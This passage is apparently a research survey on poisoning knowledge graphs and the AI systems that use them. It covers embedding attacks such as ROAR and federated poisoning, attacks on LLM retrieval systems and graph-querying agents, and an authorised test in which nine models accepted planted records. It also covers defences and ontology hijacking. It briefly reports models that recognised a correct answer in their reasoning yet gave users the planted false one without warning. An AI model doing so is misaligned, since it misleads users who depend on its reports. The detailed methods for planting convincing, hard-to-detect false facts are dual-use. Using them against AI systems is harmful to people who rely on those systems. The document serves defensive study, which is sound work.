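*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes ROAR, an attack that comes closer to what a malicious curator might want. ROAR attacks systems that answer compound questions, such as how to counter malware that targets a certain program and also floods websites with traffic. Such a system starts from the entities the question names, applies a learned operation for each relation, and combines the conditions into a single point. It then returns the entities nearest to that point.

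The attacker chooses a trigger and an answer. The trigger is a piece of a question, such as "treatment for an illness that causes a sore throat", and the aim is to make every question containing it produce the chosen answer while other questions work normally. In symbols, the attacker looks for entity positions that minimise

E[Δ(q, a\*)] over target questions + λ · E[Δ(q, correct answer)] over all other questions

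where E is an average, Δ is the distance from the question's point to an answer, a\* is the answer the attacker wants, and λ sets how much weight to give to hiding the attack. The attacker then searches for false facts that would push training toward those positions.

Xi and colleagues gave their attacker much less information than the earlier papers did. The attacker has half of the graph's facts for most tests and 70% for the security graph. The attacker knows the general type of embedding, but not the exact model, the training questions or the questions users will ask. By default, the attacker adds 100 false facts, and each must be plausible in form. For instance, an attack can be linked to a piece of malware only if the graph already links things of those two kinds.

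The researchers built a security graph of about a million facts from public vulnerability records and attack descriptions, and a medical graph of 5.6 million facts from drug databases. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared in the system's top five.

| Type of question | Before the attack | After 100 false facts | With misleading evidence as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
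| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Countering a software vulnerability | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Identifying a vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The paper's headline rate of 0.97 requires the attacker to influence the question as well as the graph, for example by having malware show extra symptoms that an analyst will then include in a search, so a curator acting alone can't reach it. With false facts alone, the rate was 0.86. The attacker's answer to the treatment question was throat lozenges, a fairly believable remedy for a sore throat that was already in the top five one time in ten. The diagnosis rate of 0.37 is a better guide to what happens when the attacker's answer is less likely to be in the top five to begin with.

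The 100 false facts make up less than 0.002% of the medical graph and lowered accuracy on other questions by about 0.05 at most, so someone testing the system on a general sample of questions would probably not notice them. Versions of the two earlier kinds of attack, direct edits and inference patterns, reached no more than 0.36 on treatment questions with the same number of false facts. Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to ROAR's use of sample questions, since the older methods only bring the trigger's entities closer to the answer.

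ROAR sometimes did worse with 200 false facts than with 100, probably because the attacker picks each fact separately and the facts start to interfere with one another. The attack also weakened when a question contained more conditions, since each condition is a separate constraint on the answer.

The paper tries two countermeasures. The first removes the facts that fit worst with the embeddings around them. Removing the worst 30% instead of the worst 10% lowered the attack's success on vulnerability questions by 0.23. But the system's accuracy on ordinary vulnerability questions fell from 1.00 with no filtering to 0.72 with 30% removed. In a graph of a million facts, removing 30% discards about 300,000 to catch some of 100 planted ones. The second countermeasure trains the system on questions with misleading evidence added. This can't help against an attacker who only plants facts, because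 the questions are then genuine.

### Sabotage without a target

In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier studies assumed attackers know more than they realistically could. In an online shop, for example, nobody knows in advance which recommendations the model will have to make. Their attacker sees the training graph but neither the model nor the test facts, and tries to make the model's predictions worse overall.

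The method uses rules that software extracts from the triples. These rules are statistical regularities, not axioms that someone wrote into an ontology. One reliable rule is that a person born in a city was born in the country where that city lies. The attacker can damage the graph by deleting triples that support the most reliable rules. The attacker can also take unreliable rules, make them worse by swapping a relation, and add the triples they imply. One such rule might be that people were born in whatever country they studied in.

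The main tests changed 10% of the training triples, about 27,000 in FB15k-237 and 8,700 in WN18RR. On FB15k-237, the attack's additions cut TransE's Hits@10 from 48.2% to 42.3%, while the same number of random false triples cut it to 44.3%. The gap was nearly as small in many other tests. The attack outperformed random changes most clearly against models that themselves learn rules. On WN18RR, additions cut the Hits@10 of one of these models, NCRL, from 60.9% to 43.7%, while random ones cut it to 53.0%. R-GCN, which passes information between neighbouring entities, didn't get worse on that dataset.

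This kind of sabotage has little effect for the work it requires of a curator. Entering 27,000 false triples would take years by hand, or require an import program, and would do only modestly more damage than a careless import full of random errors. The targeted attacks have much larger effects on their target facts, with far fewer edits.

### Embeddings that pass between organisations

So far the attacker has edited the same graph the model learns from. In federated training, several organisations build a model together without showing each other their facts. Each one trains on its own graph and sends its embeddings to a central server, which combines them and sends the result back. Hospitals might do this to benefit from each other's records while keeping them private.

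Suppose two pharmacies train this way, and both have Zelvat in their catalogues. The honest pharmacy's graph puts Zelvat at (0, 0). A curator at the other pharmacy has entered the two false triples, so its graph puts Zelvat at (−0.67, 0.67). If the server averages the two, both pharmacies receive (−0.33, 0.33). At the honest pharmacy, the landing point is now 0.94 from the false maker, down from 1.41, even though its own catalogue has never linked Zelvat to that maker.

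One round of averaging doesn't put the false maker ahead of Norvane, and the honest pharmacy's next round of training would move Zelvat back. But an attacker who controls what a pharmacy sends to the server has more freedom than a curator, and could skip the false triples and send (−2, 2) as Zelvat's position. The average would be (−1, 1), and at the honest pharmacy Zelvat plus "made by" would land exactly on the false maker. A server could discard such extreme values, but small shifts repeated over many rounds would be harder to filter out.

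Cleaning up is also harder, because the honest pharmacy received only numbers, with no record of their source, and can't use them to find the false triple. *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) develops an attack on this arrangement. *LLMAtKGE* (2025) cites that paper and uses large language models to attack embeddings, aiming to make the attacks explainable. If a language model can pick damaging facts from their meaning alone, an attacker would have less need for the victim's embeddings.

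### What a curator has, and what the experiments assume

A curator usually has the graph but not the model. Zhang's attack and both of Bhardwaj's start from the embeddings of a clean model, which may belong to another department or to a company that downloaded the graph. Without access to that model, the curator can train a substitute on the same data. ROAR worked with a substitute built from half of the medical graph, and a curator can normally read the whole graph. Choosing the wrong type of model for the substitute weakens the attack more. When Xi and colleagues gave the attacker a substitute of a different type, false facts raised the success rate on treatment questions by 0.50 instead of 0.76, and on vulnerability questions by only 0.14 instead of 0.50.

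Write access is a larger difference between the experiments and a real attack. In every experiment, the researchers put the edits straight into the training data and retrained at once. A curator's edit has to pass review and format checks and stay in the graph until the next training run, which may be months away. An attacker using a compromised curator's account has less time to make edits than an insider, because the account's owner may notice the strange edits or change the password.

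In the experiments, one deletion usually did more damage than several additions, but many graphs restrict deletion to a few people or keep a record of deletions. An insider who can't delete facts has to rely on additions, and on the denser datasets the targeted additions in the 2019 and 2021 papers often did little more damage than random ones. ROAR, which used 100 additions for each trigger, is the main exception.

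In some ways, though, the attacker's job is harder in the experiments than in practice. In the 2021 decoy attack, the attacker could not add the decoy itself, because the standard test ignores any wrong answer that is already in the graph. A real curator can enter the false maker directly, as in the Zelvat example. A curator who wants Norvane to lose credit for Zelvat also knows exactly which prediction to change, whereas someone trying to ruin a recommendation system may be unable to predict what the model will be asked.

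The datasets are another reason for caution. WN18RR, which produced many of the largest effects, has about two triples per entity, while FB15k-237 has about 19. Large working graphs may be denser still, which ought to protect them, but ROAR's medical graph has about 66 facts per entity and gave both the highest and the lowest success rates for false facts. Some entities also have far fewer facts than the average, so a graph with millions of facts about common drugs may have only three about Zelvat.

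## What does a language model do with facts an insider has falsified?

Unlike an embedding model, which learns only from the graph, a language model has also learned from much of the web, so it can sometimes reject a false triple that conflicts with its training. Researchers have measured how often this happens, first in systems that retrieve triples for the model and then with agents that query a graph themselves. The evidence comes from experiments and one authorised security test. No real attack of this kind seems to have been reported.

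### Completing a false chain

Zhao and colleagues attacked retrieval systems by adding only a few triples per question. Their method adds one false fact to the end of a chain of true ones. Suppose the pharmacy's catalogue also records that Norvane is based in Denmark, and someone asks which country Zelvat's maker comes from. The system goes from Zelvat to Norvane and from Norvane to Denmark. The attack then takes three steps:

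1. Ask a language model for five wrong but plausible answers, and match them to entities already in the graph. Portugal would do. A batch number would not, because the model that writes the final answer would probably reject it as a country.
2. Use a second language model, trained on the graph, to propose chains of relations that could answer the question, here "made by" followed by "based in".
3. Follow each chain up to its last step and attach the wrong answer there. The new triple is (Norvane, based in, Portugal).

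The attacker doesn't need to know that the right answer is Denmark. If the graph contains no suitable chain, the method builds one through a randomly chosen entity, and a reviewer would spot that chain more easily.

The tests used WebQSP (1,628 questions) and CWQ (3,531 questions), two public sets of questions about Freebase. Each question comes with its own extract of about 4,200 triples, to which the researchers added at most 20, or about 0.5%. They attacked RoG and GCR, which retrieve whole chains, and SubgraphRAG and G-retriever, which pick out a small part of the graph. The table gives the results on WebQSP.

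| System | Answer exactly right, before and after | At least one right answer, before and after | Attacker's answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 45.8% → 8.9% | 85.9% → 75.6% | 42.8% |
| SubgraphRAG | 51.3% → 27.5% | 80.3% → 76.0% | 18.9% |
| GCR | 44.3% → 34.5% | 89.8% → 85.8% | 14.4% |
| G-retriever | 31.9% → 25.9% | 72.4% → 67.4% | 15.0% |

Twenty random false triples per question did much less damage, lowering RoG's share of exactly right answers only to 40.9%.

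The exact-match score fell from 45.8% to 8.9%, but a single extra wrong answer is enough to spoil an exact match. The share of questions with no right answer at all, which is the attacker's stated goal, rose by only four to ten percentage points, so the attack usually put wrong answers beside the right one. One question was, in effect, what language people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, to office. RoG answered "Spanish" before the attack and "Italian, German, French and Spanish" after it. A reader might notice that something is wrong with that list, but a program that takes the first item would return "Italian".

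RoG would also have done better against an attacker with less suitable tools. The attack proposed its chains with the same language model that RoG uses to decide which chains to look for, so the false triples were where RoG would search. A curator could also use that model, which is public, but would find it harder to predict the searches of a company's private retriever.

Retrieval offered almost no protection. For more than 90% of questions, the two systems examined in detail, RoG and SubgraphRAG, retrieved at least one planted triple. The language model then filtered out some of the planted triples. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG used the false answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one. When a model did accept planted answers, they usually made up a large part of its response.

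Zhao and colleagues also tested RoG with six different language models writing its answers, and concluded that models better at reasoning over graphs are more sensitive to poisoning. Their figures support this only weakly. The models lost between 36% and 46% of their original F1, a score that rewards answers for being both correct and complete, and the weakest model, Llama 2, lost 44%. The newest of the six was a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, so the individual rates are now mainly of historical interest.

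### Deleting the facts behind a query

In some systems, the language model cannot check the answer. MST5, for example, uses a model to translate a question into SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF graphs, and returns whatever the query finds. In *LoSA*, Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues (2025) attacked MST5 by deleting true triples, without adding any.

The attacker can edit the graph and ask the system questions but knows nothing about how it works inside. For each target question, the attack obtains the query and its answer. It collects the triples that mention the answer and use a relation from the query, then deletes up to a fixed number of them. Suppose someone asks the pharmacy for Norvane's oldest product and the correct answer is Zelvat. If the attacker has deleted "Zelvat is made by Norvane", the system wrongly returns the second-oldest product, even though every triple still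 in the catalogue is true.

Pokharel and colleagues began with 486 questions and kept the 208 that had a usable query and an entity as the answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the system gave a different, non-empty answer. Deleting up to seven triples worked best, changing 33.3% of answers on DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, and 11.4% on Wikidata. Deleting up to eleven lowered the rates to 23.1% and 8.9%, because more questions then had no answer. If empty answers count as successes, the best rates rise to about 70% on DBpedia and 60% on Wikidata.

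Wikidata did better, probably because it records more facts in several ways, as Pokharel and colleagues suggest, so a query can still find the answer after some deletions. The most vulnerable questions required a comparison, such as finding the longest or oldest item, or combined several conditions or relations. A question like "Who makes Zelvat?" depends on one triple, and deleting it leaves a blank, which is inconvenient but not misleading.

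Deletion gives the attacker little control compared with adding false triples, because the attacker can remove Zelvat from first place but can't easily choose what replaces it. Deletion left other questions almost unaffected, and the system's F1 was 0.978 after the seven-triple attack, so a general test would probably miss the damage. The copies of DBpedia and Wikidata were from 2016 and 2020, and both graphs have changed since.

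### A security test on a graph of computer code

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues went further than either study by writing false records into a graph in everyday use. They used the 42-million-node graph of computer code, whose shared database session let any logged-in user write to it. Its nodes, or records, describe the software's functions, which function calls which, and which packages each project depends on. The graph's operators had authorised the test, and the team removed the false records afterwards.

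Someone could change the graph's description of the code without getting past a reviewer or leaving a name in the version history, as a programmer changing the code itself would have had to do. The team designed six attacks that exploit this difference.

| What the team added or changed | New records | Conclusion the attack aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| A fake new version of a software package and a fake successor to it | 3 | The fake version is the latest |
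| A malicious library two steps down a chain of dependencies | 3 | The library is a legitimate dependency |
| A function that cleans user input but doesn't exist in the code | 3 | The program is safe from SQL injection |
| A monitoring account that sends security logs to the attacker | 4 | The company is monitoring its security events |
| Insecure code presented as an established pattern | 6 | Programmers should copy the pattern |
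| Safety details on the record of an existing function | 0 | Somebody has fixed a known weakness |

In a SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. A program can prevent this by cleaning the input first. Before the team added its false records, an agent looked for such a cleaning step, found none, and said it couldn't confirm that one existed. Afterwards, it followed the invented chain of function calls in those records and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

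The first five attacks together added 19 records to the 42 million. The team didn't change any genuine record in the live graph. It tested the sixth attack by giving models a description of an altered record.

### Nine models and one leading question

For the main comparison, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool for querying the graph. For every query, the tool returned the same three prepared records, including the nonexistent cleaning function. The researchers told each model that it was a security analyst and asked whether a certain function was protected against SQL injection. They instructed it to check the graph and answer yes or no with a brief reason.

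Each model had 30 trials. The models accepted the false claim in 269 of the 270 trials, and the remaining trial timed out. The team then repeated the test with the fake package version, and the models accepted the false claim in all 270 trials.

Two members of the research team classified the answers and agreed on 94% of them, and a third settled the rest. They first marked six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers as mixed, then counted them as acceptance because each was a yes with caveats. If those six don't count as acceptance, that model's rate is 80%, while the other eight models stay at 100%. Independent raters who didn't know the hypothesis would have been better, but they probably wouldn't have changed the overall result much, since most answers were a plain yes.

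The team repeated the test with a tool that queried a real poisoned database and got the same rates, so the prepared response is also a smaller weakness than it seems.

The type of question matters much more. When the team instead asked three of the models to analyse the function's security in general, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, the models hedged instead of committing to a verdict, so the lower rates don't mean that they detected the false record. An answer that lists several possible weaknesses can easily leave that record unchallenged. The team argues that agents handle yes-or-no questions more than any other kind, but gives no data on this. Such questions do suit automated compliance checks, which have to end in a pass or a fail.

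"Yes" was also a reasonable answer to the leading question, because the records described a protected function and the model had no other evidence. A human analyst with only those records might well have said yes too, but the team didn't test any people, so the experiment can't establish whether language models are easier to mislead than human analysts. It does show that a poisoned graph can control an agent's verdict when the graph is the agent's only evidence.

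The results also come from a single graph. The team checked public documentation for four other code-analysis products against the conditions that made its attack possible, such as shared write access and no provenance on individual entries. It judged that one, Sourcegraph with its assistant Cody, met them all, but it did not test the attack on any of the four.

### What made a false record convincing

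The team tested three of the models with false records at four levels of quality. At the lowest level, the invented function had a name that suggested hacking, and no model accepted it. At the second, the name was reasonable but another detail was wrong, such as the file type, and acceptance was between 15% and 32%. At the third, the records followed the graph's naming habits and cited a recognised security standard, and at the fourth they also cited code reviews and security audits. All three models accepted the records every time at both of these levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6's acceptance rate under supposedly strict scoring is 100% at the third level in the results by level but 80% in the main test, so the exact figures are less reliable than the jump between the second and third levels.

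An insider, who already knows the graph's naming habits, probably starts at the third level.

One of the six attacks mostly failed. When the graph presented insecure code as an established pattern, the three models tested accepted it in 0 to 20% of trials. The code contained well-known mistakes, such as switching off the check that a website is genuine, and the models recognised them despite what the graph recorded. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that the models judged the content and did not check its source. This resistance works only for claims that a model can assess by itself. It would not protect the pharmacy, because the triple "Zelvat is made by Norvane" would look harmless even if it were false.

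The sixth attack changed an existing function's record to make the function appear to have safe database queries and a review by the security team. Three models accepted the altered record in all valid trials. The researchers then also showed them the earlier version, in which the function had no protection and no review. Two models still accepted the change every time, and the third did so in 28 of 29 trials.

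The earlier version didn't help because it made the change look like a repair. When programmers fix a weakness in a function, its record should change, so a real repair would have produced the same two versions. Likewise, a change in the pharmacy's record of Zelvat from Supplement to Medicine could be a lie or the result of a new licence. The two versions don't include the evidence needed to tell which, such as who made the change and whether a licence exists.

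The graph's history was more useful against invented records. When agents saw that the cleaning function was absent from an earlier version, they flagged it as suspiciously new. The team gives no rate for this test. The same check would presumably make agents doubt genuine new functions, which developers add all the time to software under development.

### Newer models and other tools

No one seems to have repeated the knowledge-graph test on newer models, but several studies from 2026 give them false information through other tools. In one experiment from *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) took web search results for 418 factual questions and replaced the right answer to each with a plausible wrong one. On average, the 14 models tested repeated the wrong answer 68% of the time. The average was 12.6% when the replacement was obviously unrelated, such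 as the number 11 as the name of Germany's chancellor.

Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) were also tested on some of the questions, and each gave the plausible wrong answer about half the time. That is much lower than the 100% in the graph test, but the two rates are hard to compare. The search questions concerned public facts that a model may have learned in training, whereas the graph test concerned whether a company's private code contained a particular function, which no model could have learned.

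Already having the right answer gave the models only partial protection. The four stronger models switched to the planted answer on 33 to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. All 14 models in the main test could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. In some of the reasoning that Yang and colleagues examined, the model questioned the result and even stated the correct answer, then gave the user the false one without a warning. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) finds that agents whose tools keep misleading them can do worse than the same agents with no information from the tool.

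It's less clear whether a model trusts a fact more because a tool delivered it. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues argue that it does, based mainly on their results for GPT-5.1. That model never accepted the false cleaning function when the team pasted the records into the prompt, but always accepted it when the records came from a tool. However, the team also worded the question differently in the two versions, which could explain some of the gap.

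A further experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests the opposite. The team varied who supplied the records, their format and two features of the prompt. The model accepted the false claim in every trial where the records were in the user's message, but in 40 to 100% of trials where a tool returned them as plain text. When the tool returned them as JSON, a structured data format, the rate was again 100%.

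Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested Claude Opus 5 on an artificial task. The model had to give the colour code of an invented item, which it couldn't know from training, or decline to answer. It gave a planted wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it, but in only 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. In a later version, the prompt told the model in advance to inspect both a tool result and a plain-text record. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in 60 of 60 when the plain-text record did. A plain-text record that the user has asked the model to read can evidently mislead it just as well as a tool result.

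### Which defences the team tested

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend read-only access as the first defence. If an agent's tools can't write to the database, nobody can use them to poison it, whichever model the agent runs on. This follows from how the permission works, so the team didn't need trials to establish it. But read-only access doesn't stop false content that arrives through an import program or from an administrator, and it can't apply to a curator whose job is to edit the graph.

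Setting up read-only access can also take more than changing one permission. The graph in the test ran on Neo4j, a widely used graph database. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), which describes a security-testing agent built on the same database, notes that Neo4j's free Community edition has no role-based access control, so read-only users require the paid Enterprise edition. Instead, the software that connects the agent to the database limits its access, and each write requires approval. These controls restrain the agent, but not a person who has the database password and connects another way.

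The most promising result came from giving agents a second tool, which searched the source code and reported that the cleaning function didn't exist. With the graph alone, all three models accepted the false claim every time. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it in none of ten trials each, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight. Most answers pointed out the contradiction or rejected the claim. However, four of Claude's ten answers were mixed, and the main test counted mixed answers as acceptance if they agreed with the false claim.

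A second source helps only if it clearly contradicts the graph. In another trial, an agent searched the company's records of programming tasks for evidence of the cleaning function and found none. It kept its original conclusion because, as it correctly noted, not every code change has a task record. Missing evidence in an incomplete source is therefore a weak defence.

Bronder's result was even clearer in a separate run where Claude Opus 5 could call a reliable checking tool. The model called the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false code in the 96 that contained one. But the prompt also invited the model to check, so the tool may not fully explain the result.

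This defence suits code unusually well because the graph only describes files that an agent can search. To check Zelvat's maker, the pharmacy would need something like an official product register. A second catalogue that copied its data from the first would repeat the false triple, and the agent might take the agreement as confirmation. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) studies a related problem in which a language model has to weigh several corrupted detectors that all err in the same direction.

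In the graph test, instructions to verify every tool result independently and to treat outside data as possibly compromised had no measurable effect. The models mentioned the instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false records. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify reduced the use of false results from all three kinds of tool they tested. One likely reason for the difference is that a model with only a single graph tool has no way to verify its results. In the web-search test, an agent could search again or compare the result with information it already had.

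Checks outside the model's prompt may help more. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) added a monitor that compares an agent's work with the output of its tools and flags what the agent should correct. This reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. The tools had faults, such as returning incomplete data, but were not under attack. A false record that is complete and correctly formatted would be much harder for such a monitor to detect.

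Labels warning that data may be unreliable have had mixed results. When Yang and colleagues marked search results as having low reliability, every model they tested used the false answers less often. Bronder labeled the tool result with a note that nobody had checked it, along with other details and cautions. Claude Opus 5 still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials, compared with 14 without the label. When the record was true, the model gave the right code in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11 without the label. Bronder's numbers are small and come from one artificial task.

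Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also tried a prompted sceptic, a second message used to make the model reconsider its verdict. In one version, they named the invented function and asked whether an attacker could have added it. When the data came from a tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the record as suspect in 96.7% of trials, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in every trial. The tool returned the same prepared records for every query, and the team concedes that this odd behaviour may have helped the models once the message had prompted them to check for tampering.

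The other version asked only whether any of the evidence might be unreliable. With this version, Claude objected in 100% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 96.7% and Gemini in 73.3%. But each model objected exactly as often when the data was genuine, so its objections did not indicate whether anyone had tampered with the graph.

The team doesn't report the same check on genuine data for the version that names a suspect. Without it, we can't tell whether the models detected a planted record or just followed a leading suggestion, and they might have rejected a real function just as readily. Even if the method works, someone has to know which of 42 million records to ask about, and a person who already suspects the right one can look it up in the source code.

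## How can a change to the ontology alter facts that nobody edited?

In the security test on the graph of computer code, false records misled the agents, and anyone could have looked those records up. A false axiom can do damage without any such record. Software uses this general rule to derive new facts about thousands of products, and the people who maintain those products' records see no change.

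### How a reasoner derives facts

A reasoner is software that infers facts from triples and axioms. Polleres, Hogan and colleagues set out the basic rules for web data in *RDFS & OWL Reasoning for Linked Data*. Each rule below adds a new triple when an existing triple fits an axiom. A domain axiom classifies the subject of a relation, and a range axiom classifies its object.

| Kind of axiom | Axiom | Triple in the graph | Inferred fact |
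|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass | Every Supplement is a Product | Zelvat is a Supplement | Zelvat is a Product |
| Domain | Anything that has a maker is a Product | Zelvat is made by Norvane | Zelvat is a Product |
| Range | Anything that makes something is a Company | Zelvat is made by Norvane | Norvane is a Company |
| Equivalence | Supplement and Food Supplement are the same class | W-302 is a Food Supplement | W-302 is a Supplement |

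Equivalence works in both directions, so the last axiom also makes Zelvat a Food Supplement.

The reasoner applies every rule wherever it fits, adds the results to the graph, and starts again, because an inferred fact may fit another rule. If the ontology also has the axiom "every Company is a Taxpayer", the second pass makes Norvane a Taxpayer. The reasoner stops when a pass produces nothing new, which has to happen eventually because these rules only recombine names already in the graph.

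Under these rules, a new axiom can add inferred facts but never remove any, so a false axiom adds false facts while leaving all the true ones in place.

Some systems run the reasoner in advance and store the results, while others rewrite each query when it arrives. Polleres and colleagues give an example of rewriting with FOAF (Friend of a Friend), a widely used ontology for describing people. A query for every Agent becomes a query for everything listed as an Agent, a Person or an Organization, plus everything that has made something.

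### One line and 40,000 false medicines

A curator now adds one line to the pharmacy's ontology: "anything with a batch number is a Medicine". This is a domain axiom for the relation "has batch number". Zelvat has batch number B17, so the reasoner concludes that Zelvat is a Medicine. It does the same for every other product with a batch number, so if 40,000 supplements have one, the line produces 40,000 false classifications.

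Other axioms then multiply the damage. Suppose an honest curator wrote years ago that every Medicine is a Restricted Product, which only a pharmacist may sell. That axiom is true, but the reasoner uses it on its next pass to derive another 40,000 false facts.

No product record's history shows a recent edit, and Zelvat's entry still lists the correct class, maker and batch number. In a system that rewrites questions, the false classification isn't stored anywhere, so a search of the stored triples won't find it. In a system that stores inferred facts, somebody might find "Zelvat is a Medicine" and delete it, but the next full run of the reasoner would put it back because the batch number and the axiom are still there.

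The ontology's history shows one added line, and the number of Medicines jumps by 40,000, but someone who monitors only product records will see neither of these traces.

The line also looks innocent, because a programmer could easily read it as a check that only Medicines may have batch numbers, and expect the software to reject a supplement that has one. Feeney, Mendel Gleason and Brennan, in *Linked data schemata*, say that mistakes of this kind are common, and illustrate them with an ontology in which anything with a name is both a bear and a pig. Given a man named Peter, a standard reasoner reports no error and concludes that he is a man, a bear and a pig. An insider who wrote the batch-number axiom could therefore plausibly claim to have made a beginner's mistake.

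### When a declared conflict exposes the change

Suppose the ontology also declares Supplement and Medicine disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both classes. Each of the 40,000 supplements now does, and a reasoner that checks for contradictions will report all of them. If the pharmacy runs this check before each release, it will probably catch the false axiom the same day.

The check can fail in several ways. The simplest is that nobody declared the two classes disjoint. The check also fails if a product is listed only as a Product and not as a Supplement, because the reasoner can then make it a Medicine without causing a contradiction. A curator who can add an axiom can often delete one too, so an insider might remove the disjointness declaration first.

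The reasoner may also be designed to ignore contradictions. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so a single error that causes one would make the whole graph useless. *Linked Broken Data?* (Polleres, 2009) gives this as a reason not to use complete reasoning on web data. The large reasoners that Polleres and his colleagues describe apply only rules that add facts, and keep running when two facts conflict. This makes them robust against stray errors, but they would also accept all 40,000 false medicines without a warning.

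Wikidata shows what happens when software reports conflicts without blocking them. Its editors record disjointness as ordinary statements, and separate programs list the violations for volunteers to fix or ignore. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) reports that in August 2024 there were about 9.95 million cases in which an item belonged to two classes declared disjoint, and 86,042 in which a class was a subclass of two such classes. Some items and classes are counted more than once because they violate several declarations.

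Ten million reports were too many to check by hand, so Doğan and Patel-Schneider looked for the most general class in each chain of violations, which left 14,480 classes. About three quarters of these came from one mistake in the entry for "gene". Editors had used the entry both for a sequence of bases, which is abstract information, and for the physical molecule. One statement placed "gene" under abstract things, while thousands of its subclasses also came under concrete objects. Removing that statement should clear all of these conflicts, though Doğan and Patel-Schneider had not yet removed it when they wrote.

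They treat this as an editing error, and nothing suggests an attack. But it is the closest real counterpart to the batch-number axiom, since a single line high in the ontology affected more than ten thousand classes whose own entries were not the problem. Such a line can also be hard to find. "Gene" did not itself conflict with anything, so it was not on the list of violations, and someone had to notice what the listed classes had in common.

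A conflict report also doesn't show which of the conflicting statements is false. Doğan and Patel-Schneider found some declarations that were wrong, such as one that made aircraft and watercraft disjoint even though seaplanes are both. At the pharmacy, a curator facing 40,000 conflicts might decide that the old disjointness axiom was the mistake and delete it, which would clear every report but leave every false medicine in place.

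Problems in Wikidata's classes persisted after 2024. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, Zhao and Takeda (2025) confirmed classification errors and overly general subclass links in the areas they examined. They connected these partly to Wikidata's fairly loose editorial policy, and built a tool for inspecting any item's place in the hierarchy.

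### Ontology hijacking

The pharmacy's curator changed the pharmacy's own ontology, but on the open web anyone can publish an axiom about someone else's terms. A program that collects data from many sites may then apply that axiom to all the data.

Hogan, Harth and Polleres (2008) ran into this problem while building a search engine for structured web data. In *SAOR*, they named it "ontology hijacking", meaning that new ontologies on the web redefine terms that belong to existing ones. In their example, an ontology author declares that FOAF's relation "name" is a special case of a new relation, "my name". A reasoner that accepts this will copy every FOAF name on the web into the new relation, although none of the people who published those names had heard of it.

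A second paper by the three, *Scalable Authoritative OWL Reasoning on a Billion Triples* (2008), gives a formal test. Take one source *s* out of the collection. Let A′ be the data from all the other sources, T′ the axioms from all the other sources, and T the same axioms with those of *s* included. Write Cl for everything a reasoner derives. The source is hijacking if it makes statements about a term that others use and that it has no authority over, and

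Cl_T(A′) ≠ Cl_T′(A′)

In other words, adding the source's axioms changes what follows from other people's data.

In the first paper, the team tested its reasoner on roughly a hundred million statements collected from the web. In the second, it used 1.1 billion statements from 6.5 million sources. Only about 0.7% of these were axioms, but even with hijacking blocked, the reasoner still used them to infer 1.925 billion new statements. *Scalable authoritative OWL reasoning for the web* (Hogan, Harth and Polleres, 2009), a longer account, justifies the design with undesirable examples the team found online.

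According to an answer in the online discussion *What is ontology hijacking?*, FOAF's own specification declares its class Agent equivalent to the class Agent in Dublin Core, a standard vocabulary for describing documents. Because equivalence works both ways, this makes every Dublin Core Agent a FOAF Agent, so FOAF changes the meaning of Dublin Core's data.

Feeney and colleagues later examined 91 linked ontologies, many of them among the most popular on the web, and found that 30 made assertions about terms defined elsewhere. The Bibliographic Ontology altered 50 terms from eight other vocabularies, and the Semantic Sensor Network Ontology altered 39 terms.

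The figure of 30 out of 91 overstates the danger because Feeney and colleagues counted any such assertion, whether or not it changed an inference about somebody else's data. A very common kind only told editing software how to treat an imported relation. Another kind was an incorrect statement that stopped certain tools from reporting errors, which is more harmful because it also hides real mistakes. A smaller group of ontologies knowingly changed other people's terms for convenience.

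Malice seems to have rarely caused wrong inferences on the web. In his 2009 talk, Polleres listed four causes, from most to least common: accidents, confusion between a thing and its web page, differences of opinion, and deliberately spoilt data. He gave no counts, so the order is only his judgement. His example of spoilt data was a test file he had put online himself, containing a few statements that redefined basic terms such as "subclass of". If a naive reasoner accepted them, the number of triples it derived would grow with the cube of the size of the data.

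### Authoritative reasoning

The team's remedy was to ignore axioms from sources with no authority over the terms they affect. This depends on a feature of linked data, in which the name of a term is also a web address. A document has authority over a term if the term's address leads to that document, either directly or through redirects. Polleres and colleagues write this as

auth(s) = {c : redirs(c) = s}

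where *s* is a document, *c* is a term, and redirs(c) is the page where a program ends up when it follows the address of *c*. A document also has authority over any terms in it that have no address of their own.

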